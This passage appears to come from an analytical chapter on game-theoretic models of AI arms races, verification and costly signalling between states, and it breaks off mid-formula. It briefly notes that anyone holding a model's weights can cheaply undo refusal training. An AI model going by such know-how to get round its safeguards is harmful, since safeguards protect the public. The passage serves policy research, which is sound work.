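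## Do states take more care when they can see each other's capabilities?

An inspection for secret training runs may also reveal how advanced B is, which can affect how carefully A tests its own systems even if nobody has cheated. A can slow down and test properly if B is far behind, but may skip the tests to stay in front if B is only weeks behind. Whether this knowledge makes the world safer depends on how close the rivals are, how much luck the race involves and whether either side can respond to what it learns.

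### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

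Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, which we can call ignorance, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Under secrecy, each team knows only its own capability. Under openness, every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

Take two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, so that each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster.

When neither team knows the other's capability, both choose full safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent, but its system would work only 90 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of success would fall slightly, to 49 per cent.

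Under secrecy, each team sets its safety level at half its own capability. If the rival does this, the rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with capability *x* and safety level *s* then wins with probability *x* − *s* and wins without a disaster with probability *s*(*x* − *s*), which is largest when *s* is half of *x*. Weak teams take big risks because they can win only by skimping on safety. The stronger team always wins, with an average safety level of two thirds, so the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

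Under openness, the laggard can see how far it would have to cut its safety to overtake the leader. Because the laggard has nothing to lose by doing so, the leader can stay ahead only if its own level of safety is no greater than the size of its lead. A leader that is more than 1 ahead can be completely safe, but one that is 0.2 ahead must accept an 80 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 42 per cent.

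The average conceals large differences between pairs:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster under secrecy | Risk of disaster under openness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

Openness about capabilities is very harmful when strong teams discover that they are almost level. It helps when the leader learns that it has a comfortable lead, and it can help when a weak leader would otherwise have taken even more risk. With these settings, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in other cases.

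Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but under their own formulas openness can be safer than secrecy. If µ and *e* are both 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent under ignorance, 78 per cent under secrecy and 67 per cent under openness. Here the teams differ little in ability and can gain a lot by cutting corners, so secrecy is already very dangerous. Ignorance is the safest condition in both examples, but inspections can't remove a government's knowledge of its own laboratories, so the relevant comparison for a verification agreement is between secrecy and openness.

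Openness in this model also covers less than an AI agreement might. The teams know each other's capabilities, but neither can check how carefully the other tests its systems, or promise to be careful if the other is. Under Gan's matched safety research, inspectors would check how carefully each side tests as well as its capabilities.

### How luck reverses the result

In the model above, the higher score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, two states race to develop a dangerous military technology, and the state with the lower score can still win through luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time when *m* is 2, 77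 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

When luck plays a larger part in the race, states take more care, because cutting corners does less to change their odds of winning. This effect is strongest between rivals who know they are close in capability. Suppose two states know that they are equal, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. The formulas then give a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. When *m* is 20, both choose 0.1 and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. When *m* is 6, they choose 0.33, and when it is 2 or less they are completely safe.

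As luck plays a larger part in who wins, safety improves more slowly when states hide their capabilities than when they reveal them. A state that knows it is weak, but cannot see its rival's capabilities, cuts corners in the hope that the rival is weak too. If luck plays no part, this recklessness matters only when the rival is in fact weak, but with luck the reckless state sometimes beats a careful, stronger one, and everyone bears the risks of the technology it built. If the weak state could see its rival's capabilities, it would know how far behind it was and how little it could gain by cutting corners.

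Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when the race is less decisive, but more dangerous than secrecy when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at *m* = 6. They also find that ignorance is never more dangerous than secrecy.

AI is hard to place on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with new fields and the early stages of research, and high decisiveness with established fields and the final stages. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of what a bomb would require, and the race became faster and less careful. A compute threshold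 makes sense only if more computing fairly reliably produces a stronger system, which suggests that a small lead in AI already matters a lot. But nobody knows which research idea will matter most five years from now. If decisiveness does rise as the goal gets closer, inspections that reveal capabilities are most useful early on, when governments probably feel the least need for them.

The historical evidence is thinner than the theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with secret or public capabilities:

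- **Large gap, secret.** In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four.
- **Small gap, public.** The launch of Sputnik showed Washington that it was narrowly behind in space, and it hurried its own satellite programme.
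- **Small gap, secret.** South Africa built nuclear weapons without publicity, and its rivals did not start a race.
- **Large gap, public.** Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These cases show that beliefs about a gap affect how hard states compete. They provide much less evidence about safety, because building missiles faster is different from testing them less, and each case has other plausible explanations. The missile race is the most useful case for a verifier because Khrushchev's boast produced the fear that comes with secrecy. An inspector who could have confirmed that there were only four missiles might have prevented much of the build-up.

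Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume at first that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. In AI, the loser would probably deploy its system too. When they allow for this, the risk rises in all three conditions, because each state alone bears the burden of its caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

### Pacing a race that both sides can watch

States in these models choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. Over a longer period, seeing a rival's capabilities also lets each side slow down on condition that the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a working paper dated 24 September. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called that month for developers to "pace the frontier". They model two profit-maximising firms, not governments. In a footnote, they say only that they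 think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between these two. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike only once the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. From then on it can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

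Two patterns of behaviour can be equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour while the other's stays the same. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level on the safety limit advance together at speed *g*. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and *g* be 0.5, and suppose that the hazard is constant beyond the safety limit. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5. If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that races too gains (1 − *g*)α, or 1, compared with moving at the safe speed. These two numbers divide the possible hazards into three regions:

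| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | The extra growth is worth the risk even when both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both do at least as well by pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

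When the hazard rises as the firms move further past the limit, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant rate, which they call the effective hazard, and the cutoffs stay the same.

The middle region resembles the trust dilemma, since each firm needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms gain less by running ahead of it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.45 moves from the region where only racing works to the one where only pacing does. The firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted some of the harm to society, as one hopes a government does.

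### A lag before anyone sees

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have models inside their laboratories that outsiders learn about only later. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*. Discovery is certain but late, whereas Gan's inspectors might miss a secret programme altogether. Until the firm deploys the new capability, it earns no profits and creates no danger. The result depends on the effective hazard:

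- Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is.
- At or above the lower cutoff, if the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, they can sustain pacing only if *L* is no longer than a critical value, *L\**.
- When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any lag.

As in Gan's model, joint racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

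In the middle case, each firm keeps to the safe speed until it sees the other racing, and then races forever. A longer lag weakens this threat because the cheat builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, a hazard of 0.9 gives an *L\** of 0.61. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so this does not translate into months.) A firm that raced for that long while its rival kept to the safe speed would be about 0.3 ahead when the rival found out. Both would race from then on, but the cheat would keep its lead and earn about 36 per cent more than it would in a level race. If the hazard is only 0.6, *L\** falls to 0.09, so firms that fear a disaster less need to see what each other is doing sooner.

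Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a third party working inside a company could shorten the lag, and give the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example. For states, this would be an auditor who could see a system before its owner used it. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips. It might also matter more, because a state could use a hidden system to speed up its own research and build a larger lead in the same time. The model leaves out this possibility.

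Visibility helps these firms because they have a pace to keep to and can punish a departure from it. In the one-shot models, which lack both features, openness endangers rivals that are level, as these firms exactly are at the start. Publishing capabilities without an agreed pace could therefore give two close rivals more reason to hurry and leave nothing to hold them back. Capability inspections look safer as part of an agreement to pace development than as a confidence-building measure before one.

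### What people do when they fall behind

An online experiment from July 2026 gives some evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, they chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split the points if they tied.

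Winners who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of a setback when the maximum was 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent treatments and found no significant difference in how often people played Unsafe. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the most robust was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent when the race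 was level and the participant had just played Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of disadvantage was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an Unsafe choice. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the participant's opening move. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

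Every participant could see the opponent's progress throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made people more careful. Another limitation is that the setback hurt only the winner, while a disaster in the models hurts both sides. Still, the results suggest that a state that learns it is slightly behind may become less cautious, especially if it also sees its rival taking risks.

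A state that is far behind might behave differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

### Sharing knowledge in return for an exit

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that a leading state worried about a reckless laggard could share knowledge with it in exchange for its stopping. In their model, two states do research that sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which brings a large benefit to the state that makes it and a loss to the other.

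Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so both advance and the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and they go back to competing. The laggard gets tested technology without doing its own research, but it gives up its chance of winning. The leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

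Paying the laggard to stand still would often work less well than sharing knowledge with it. The gap would widen until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may never agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal.

The leader will agree to share its discoveries only if it fears losing the race or fears an accident. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to keep competing. If it is three or more, the leader expects to win anyway and doesn't share. When they reduce the loss from coming second from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer offers one. In other cases, accidents are so harmful that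 the leader will share even with a rival that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting. And if everyday advances in AI are valuable enough on their own, no gap makes a deal possible.

In the basic model, both states know exactly how far apart they are. If the leader were unsure, a capability inspection could either help or hurt the chances of a deal. In the example, the leader wants a deal if the gap is two discoveries but not if it is three, so an inspection that corrected its estimate from two to three would end its interest, and the reverse correction would create it. A laggard therefore has some reason to look stronger than it is, much as Khrushchev did.

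Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when transformative AI is probably far away or accidents would do great harm. In other cases, the leader refuses the deal from the start because the laggard would cheat. A deal can also work when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, if the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule. These results are encouraging, but they come from numerical examples, and the knowledge that keeps the laggard's threat credible would also leave the leader little time to respond if the laggard attempted a breakout.

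The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the need to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but many countries without nuclear weapons refused to give up the option of building them without getting something in return. Several were close enough to a bomb for their refusal to matter. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection. Stafford and Trager take this as evidence that such a trade can work, though they also cite research suggesting that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. Separating permitted knowledge from forbidden knowledge would probably be even harder in AI, because the methods behind an ordinary model are often the starting point for a more powerful one.

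American export controls on advanced processors suggest that the United States is unwilling to make such a trade. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader refuses to share when it doubts that the laggard can catch up, or when it values its everyday advantage more than avoiding a race.

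## Can a state show good intentions by accepting inspection?

Inspectors can count B's chips and test its models, but they cannot see what B would do with a lead. A may still learn something from B's decision to let them in, if a state with worse intentions would have kept them out. Economists call this costly signalling. An action reveals a hidden trait when only those who have the trait find it worth the sacrifice.

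Suppose B is either restrained, meaning that it would not exploit an advantage over A, or exploitative, meaning that it would. If B accepts inspection, A trusts it, and B gains 5 from that trust. A restrained B loses 2 from inspection, through disruption and lost secrecy. An exploitative B loses 8, because it must also abandon or move its secret work. The numbers are illustrative.

| Type of B | Value of trust | Cost of inspection | Net gain from accepting |
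|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Exploitative | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Exploitative, with cheap evasion | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If accepting inspection means a loss of 8 for an exploitative B, only a restrained B accepts, so A learns which type it faces. If an exploitative B finds a way to hide its work and cuts that loss to 4, both types accept, and A can no longer tell them apart by their acceptance. A restrained B then loses its means of proving its restraint, even though it has not changed.

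A could try to restore the signal by demanding more intrusive inspections. If these lowered both types' payoffs from accepting by 2, the exploitative type would refuse and the restrained type would still gain 1. If they lowered them by 4, both types would refuse. Tougher terms therefore help only within a narrow range.

The example also assumes that A rewards acceptance. In the first section, A began with a 40 per cent estimate that B was cooperative and needed more than 50 per cent before it would comply. If both types always accepted, the estimate would stay at 40 per cent and A would not trust B, so B would have no reason to accept. In an equilibrium between these extremes, an exploitative B accepts two thirds of the time and A trusts an accepting B 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, all 40 cooperative states and 40 of the 60 exploitative ones accept, so acceptance raises A's estimate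 only to 50 per cent. The 20 states that refuse are all exploitative.

### What kind of cost makes a promise believable?

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the standard account of costly signals in international relations, and it concerns threats. A leader who wants others to believe a threat can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish him for abandoning. Fearon's model has equilibria in which leaders never bluff with either signal. Leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

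Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. A pure sunk cost can only signal what a state wants, whereas tying its hands also changes what the state will find worth doing later.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal, classified by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct. The last column of the table below applies the four kinds to an AI agreement.

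| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct matter? | Possible form in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building inspection posts at data centres |
| Instalment | Later | No | Hosting resident inspectors every year |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its promise | Sanctions after a violation |

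In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made people find a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

Andrew Kydd's 2005 work on trust, which Quek lists among the applications of costly signalling, deals with reassurance between states that may want only security but suspect each other, much as in the trust dilemma. To reassure A, B must do something that a state seeking security would do but a state planning to exploit A would not. This is difficult because both types want A's trust. In the two payoff tables of the first section, either type of B gets 2 if both states cheat. If A trusts B, either type gets 4, the cooperative type by complying and the exploitative type by cheating. Both types therefore gain 2 from A's trust, so accepting inspection can distinguish them only if the inspection itself lowers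 the exploitative type's payoff more.

### When the exploitative state has more to gain

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder case, in which being trusted is worth more to a state that would exploit the trust than to one that would not. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An unconvinced rival might attack first if it expected to be defenceless later. The paper is about American promises rather than inspection, but its reasoning also applies to a state that admits inspectors in order to look restrained.

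Only the leading state has private information in their game, which runs as follows:

1. The leader learns whether it is restrained or exploitative, while the rival knows only the odds. The leader then chooses a signal with a cost of *m*.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side *c*.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way by every means of power and to stay in that position. It then decides whether to exploit the advantage. Doing so brings an exploitative leader V<sub>D</sub> and a restrained one no gain, and it costs the rival V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal.

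Suppose each side would lose 10 in an attack, and exploitation would gain an exploitative leader 30 and lose the rival 50. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the attack. An exploitative leader would accept up to 40, because peace would save it 10 and let it gain 30 from exploitation. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the exploitative leader would therefore also deter the restrained one, so the rival cannot use sunk costs to tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whatever it does with its advantage.

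This is a serious problem for inspection as a signal. In the opening example, the exploitative type would refuse inspection because accepting it lowered its payoff by 8, while the trust it earned raised its payoff by only 5. If trust added 12 because it cleared the way to a breakout, that state would accept the same inspection and gain 4 overall.

With tied hands, if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 30, an exploitative leader gains nothing by using its advantage, so it holds back. Both types make the promise, so the rival still doesn't know which it faces, but it no longer has a reason to attack. The threshold is the same for reducible costs. Patell and Guest find that the promise separates the two types only under a special assumption, that an exploitative leader dreads leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If leaving it unused is at least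 as bad for that leader as a war now, and the penalty is at least 40, it would rather face the attack than make the promise. The same assumption does not separate the types under sunk or instalment costs.

Applied to inspection, these results suggest that hosting inspectors is weak evidence of good intentions, even when it is expensive or humiliating. Inspection reassures other states mainly by making cheating more likely to be punished, which can also deter a state with bad intentions.

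### Changes of power and changes of mind

A penalty large enough to deter the leader today may be too small once the leader has its advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If powerful AI makes the leader's economy many times larger, a fixed deposit becomes a much weaker deterrent. If AI raises the gain from exploitation from 30 to 300, a penalty of 30 offsets only a tenth of that gain. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state may not need those dealings. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit.

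The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. Elections replace the people who made the promise, and those who stay may develop new ambitions once they have overwhelming power. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader becomes exploitative. If the rival expects an exploitative leader to break the promise, it refrains from attacking only while *p*V<sub>B</sub> is no more than *c*, which limits *p* to 20 per cent with the numbers above. If the annual chance of such a change is 5 per cent, the cumulative chance exceeds 20 per cent in the fifth year, even if the rival is certain that today's leader is restrained.

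Patell and Guest say this also threatens the tied-hands agreement. But in their model, a penalty of at least V<sub>D</sub> deters even a leader that has become exploitative. A change of type should therefore matter only if the penalty is smaller than what the new leader would gain. That is quite possible, since the power shift may raise the gain at the same time.

Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The combined chance is about 22 per cent, just above the limit. If new safeguards lowered the chance of exploitation to 50 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would no longer gain by attacking.

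Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures for this purpose. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide its AI models, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. None of these measures alone would hold back a determined president, but each would make aggression somewhat harder or more politically damaging.

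### Taking the option away

A stronger commitment would remove the leader's ability to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It may work where signals fail because the rival no longer has to know whether the leader has good intentions, guess how tempting the advantage will become, or trust future governments.

The leader could, for example, build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower another country, or that refuse to use them. It could also build weapons, known as active shields, that fire only in response to an attack. A narrower version would disable a missile if it crossed into the rival's airspace. Patell and Guest think a rule like this may be easier to agree on, and the weapon harder to deceive, because the weapon has to detect only its own location, not who started the war.

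But the rival must be able to check that the option is gone. For AI, it would need evidence that the systems it knows about are safe and that no dangerous systems exist elsewhere, which includes searching for the secret training runs described earlier. Even an accurate test of a known model might not stay valid for long, since anyone with the model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. A system that is harmless in itself could still help someone invent a weapon or build a more dangerous successor.

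One of Patell and Guest's proposals is for the United States to keep many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips, which would both penalize the United States and physically constrain it. An ordinary deposit has a return date, and an exploitative state could wait until then before breaking its promise. The United States would not need a return date for the chips because it could use them throughout. The host would still have to destroy the chips before an American attack could recover them.

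Limiting the total number of chips each country owns would be a milder way to remove options. Each state could still cheat, but a secret run would be slower. Gan's results on the shrinking response window also support such a limit. Governments may resist even that. Reiter (2025) argues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about tied hands, that states avoid giving up flexibility. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their more drastic mechanisms today.

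### What a refusal means

A can be wrong to treat a refusal of inspection as a confession, because states that are not exploitative may also refuse. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows why, using a model of weapons of mass destruction. A big power suspects that a small power has such weapons and must decide whether to attack. The small power can pay to develop them, with some chance of success, and can then admit or refuse inspectors who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing.

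Suppose the big power has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove that never attacks, a 20 per cent chance of being a hawk that attacks whether or not the small power has weapons, and a 50 per cent chance of being an opportunist that attacks only if it expects little resistance. If inspections reveal everything, the small power faces a 70 per cent chance of attack if it is unarmed but only 20 per cent if it is armed, so it has a strong reason to arm. If the big power cannot tell whether the small power is armed, the chance of attack is the same either way. Weapons would still help the small power fight, but it has less reason to buy them because it already has what Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt".

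A small power that has weapons may also refuse to show them. There is a small chance that its leader would share them with terrorists, and in this equilibrium the big power treats open possession as a sign of such a leader. Because armed and unarmed states both refuse inspection, the big power can't tell from a refusal whether a state has weapons.

In another equilibrium, the small power admits inspectors only when it is armed, because showing its weapons deters the opportunists. Refusal therefore means that it is unarmed, and a big power that took refusal as a sign of weapons would be wrong.

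Whether inspections make the big power better off depends on how much the weapons cost to develop:

- If they are very expensive, a normal small power will not try to build them even when it cannot hide its weakness. The usual argument for inspection is then correct.
- In a middle range, ambiguity discourages the small power from arming so much that doves, hawks and opportunists all prefer it to full inspection.
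- If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists prefer inspections that show them when an attack is safe.

A demand for inspection can also be a signal. In a third equilibrium, opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks, make tough demands for inspection, while doves and hawks send conciliatory messages to discourage arming. A small power that receives a tough demand therefore has good reason to think the other side would exploit any weakness it found.

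Baliga and Sjöström point to Iraq, which had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and seems to have deliberately kept others unsure whether it had them in both periods. When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel's ambiguity about nuclear weapons may serve the opposite purpose, deterring its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

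The comparison with AI has limits because the model depends on a threat of invasion and on weapons that inspectors can identify with certainty. Still, a state that lags in AI might refuse inspection to hide how far behind it is. Stafford and Trager's laggard has a similar motive, because it does better if it looks close to the leader. Other compliant states may refuse because they fear espionage.

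A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when compliant states rarely refuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is cheating and that a cheater would refuse 90 per cent of the time. A refusal raises the chance of cheating to 86 per cent if a compliant state would refuse 10 per cent of the time, but only to 50 per cent if it would refuse 60 per cent of the time. A could learn more from B's answer by asking for an inspection that reveals less about B's strength, since a compliant B would then have less reason to refuse.

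### Would a rival sign in order to cheat?

Some sceptics worry more when a rival accepts than when it refuses. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They cite as precedents German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control.

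In signalling terms, they are saying that a Chinese signature would prove nothing because an exploitative China would sign as readily as a restrained one. In the opening illustration, this is true whenever signing and evading inspection lowers the cheater's payoff by less than 5, counting both the work of hiding and the risk of being caught. If hiding lowers the payoff by 2 and being caught lowers it by 10, the expected loss exceeds 5 once the chance of detection is above 30 per cent.

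But the claim that China would sign in order to cheat could be wrong, either because China might not sign or because it might sign and then find that complying gives it a higher payoff. Gan's payoffs (1.0 for an open race, 2.5 for mutual compliance and 3.2 for a successful breakout) show how much the conditions for these two outcomes differ. Let *q* again be the chance of timely detection, and let *h* be the amount that hiding a breakout subtracts from the payoff. Ignoring the burden of monitoring, a state that signs and cheats has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q* − *h*.

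| Chance of timely detection | Hiding cost at which compliance is at least as good | Hiding cost at which not signing is at least as good as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.76 |
| 50% | None needed | 1.10 |
| 90% | None needed | 0.22 |

With these payoffs, an exploitative state can be made to comply with much less verification than it would take to make it unwilling to sign. China's signature would then reveal nothing about its intentions, but the agreement could still work. Dodge and Hochberg treat bad intentions as decisive, but a state's conduct after signing also depends on what it would gain or lose by cheating.

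Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger if China values mutual compliance no more than an open race. China would then sign only to cheat, and verification would have to meet the much higher requirement in the last column. Dodge and Hochberg seem to assume roughly this, since they describe China's goals as fundamentally at odds with American ones. However, they do not estimate what evasion would cost or how often it would succeed.

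Hiding the hardware for a single run would probably cost little by a great power's standards. The 800 or so missing chips in the first section's example would cost $24 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Verification would therefore have to deter cheating mainly through the chance of detection and the response that followed.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification against an adversary almost impossible. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. (They say that the AI system Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage and that they edited it.) This objection is good against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. It is weaker against a compute threshold, because inspectors would look for large numbers of chips and long training runs, whatever their purpose. They add that computing time cannot be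 inspected either, but the compute accounting methods described earlier give some reason to doubt this.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite the smuggling of restricted chips as evidence that enforcement is imperfect. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers were going. But hidden supplies of chips would also undermine the export controls they recommend instead of a treaty.

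Their Versailles example points to a different weakness. They say other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it. Better inspectors would not have deterred Germany, because it had little to fear from being caught.

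## Why do states refuse inspections that would make a deal possible?

A state that is keeping its promises may still turn inspectors away, because what they learn about its defences could help a rival attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory on this fear. Arming is expensive, and two states could have negotiated the same outcome without it, so some agreement should nearly always leave both better off. The usual explanation for why they don't sign one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But either state could remove that fear by allowing unrestricted inspections, and its rival would then have no need to trust it. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse such inspections.

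### Enough to reassure, too little to help an attack

In their model, A watches and B may arm. The two states are dividing something that both want, and each round goes as follows:

1. A either acts against B or offers it a share. Acting covers any costly response to B's arms, from sanctions or a build-up of A's own forces to an invasion.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
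3. If B has accepted, it can pay to arm in secret. A successful attempt becomes public at once. A may also detect an unsuccessful one, and is more likely to do so if B is open.

Opening up also improves A's prospects in a conflict and worsens B's, since inspectors might find gaps in B's air defences or recruit a spy. Without a deal, B therefore stays closed to protect everything except its arms programme, which A already assumes exists. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect, and they get similar results.

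A workable deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must detect cheating often enough for B to prefer compliance. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, it reads

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*r* ≥ λ*g* − *k*.

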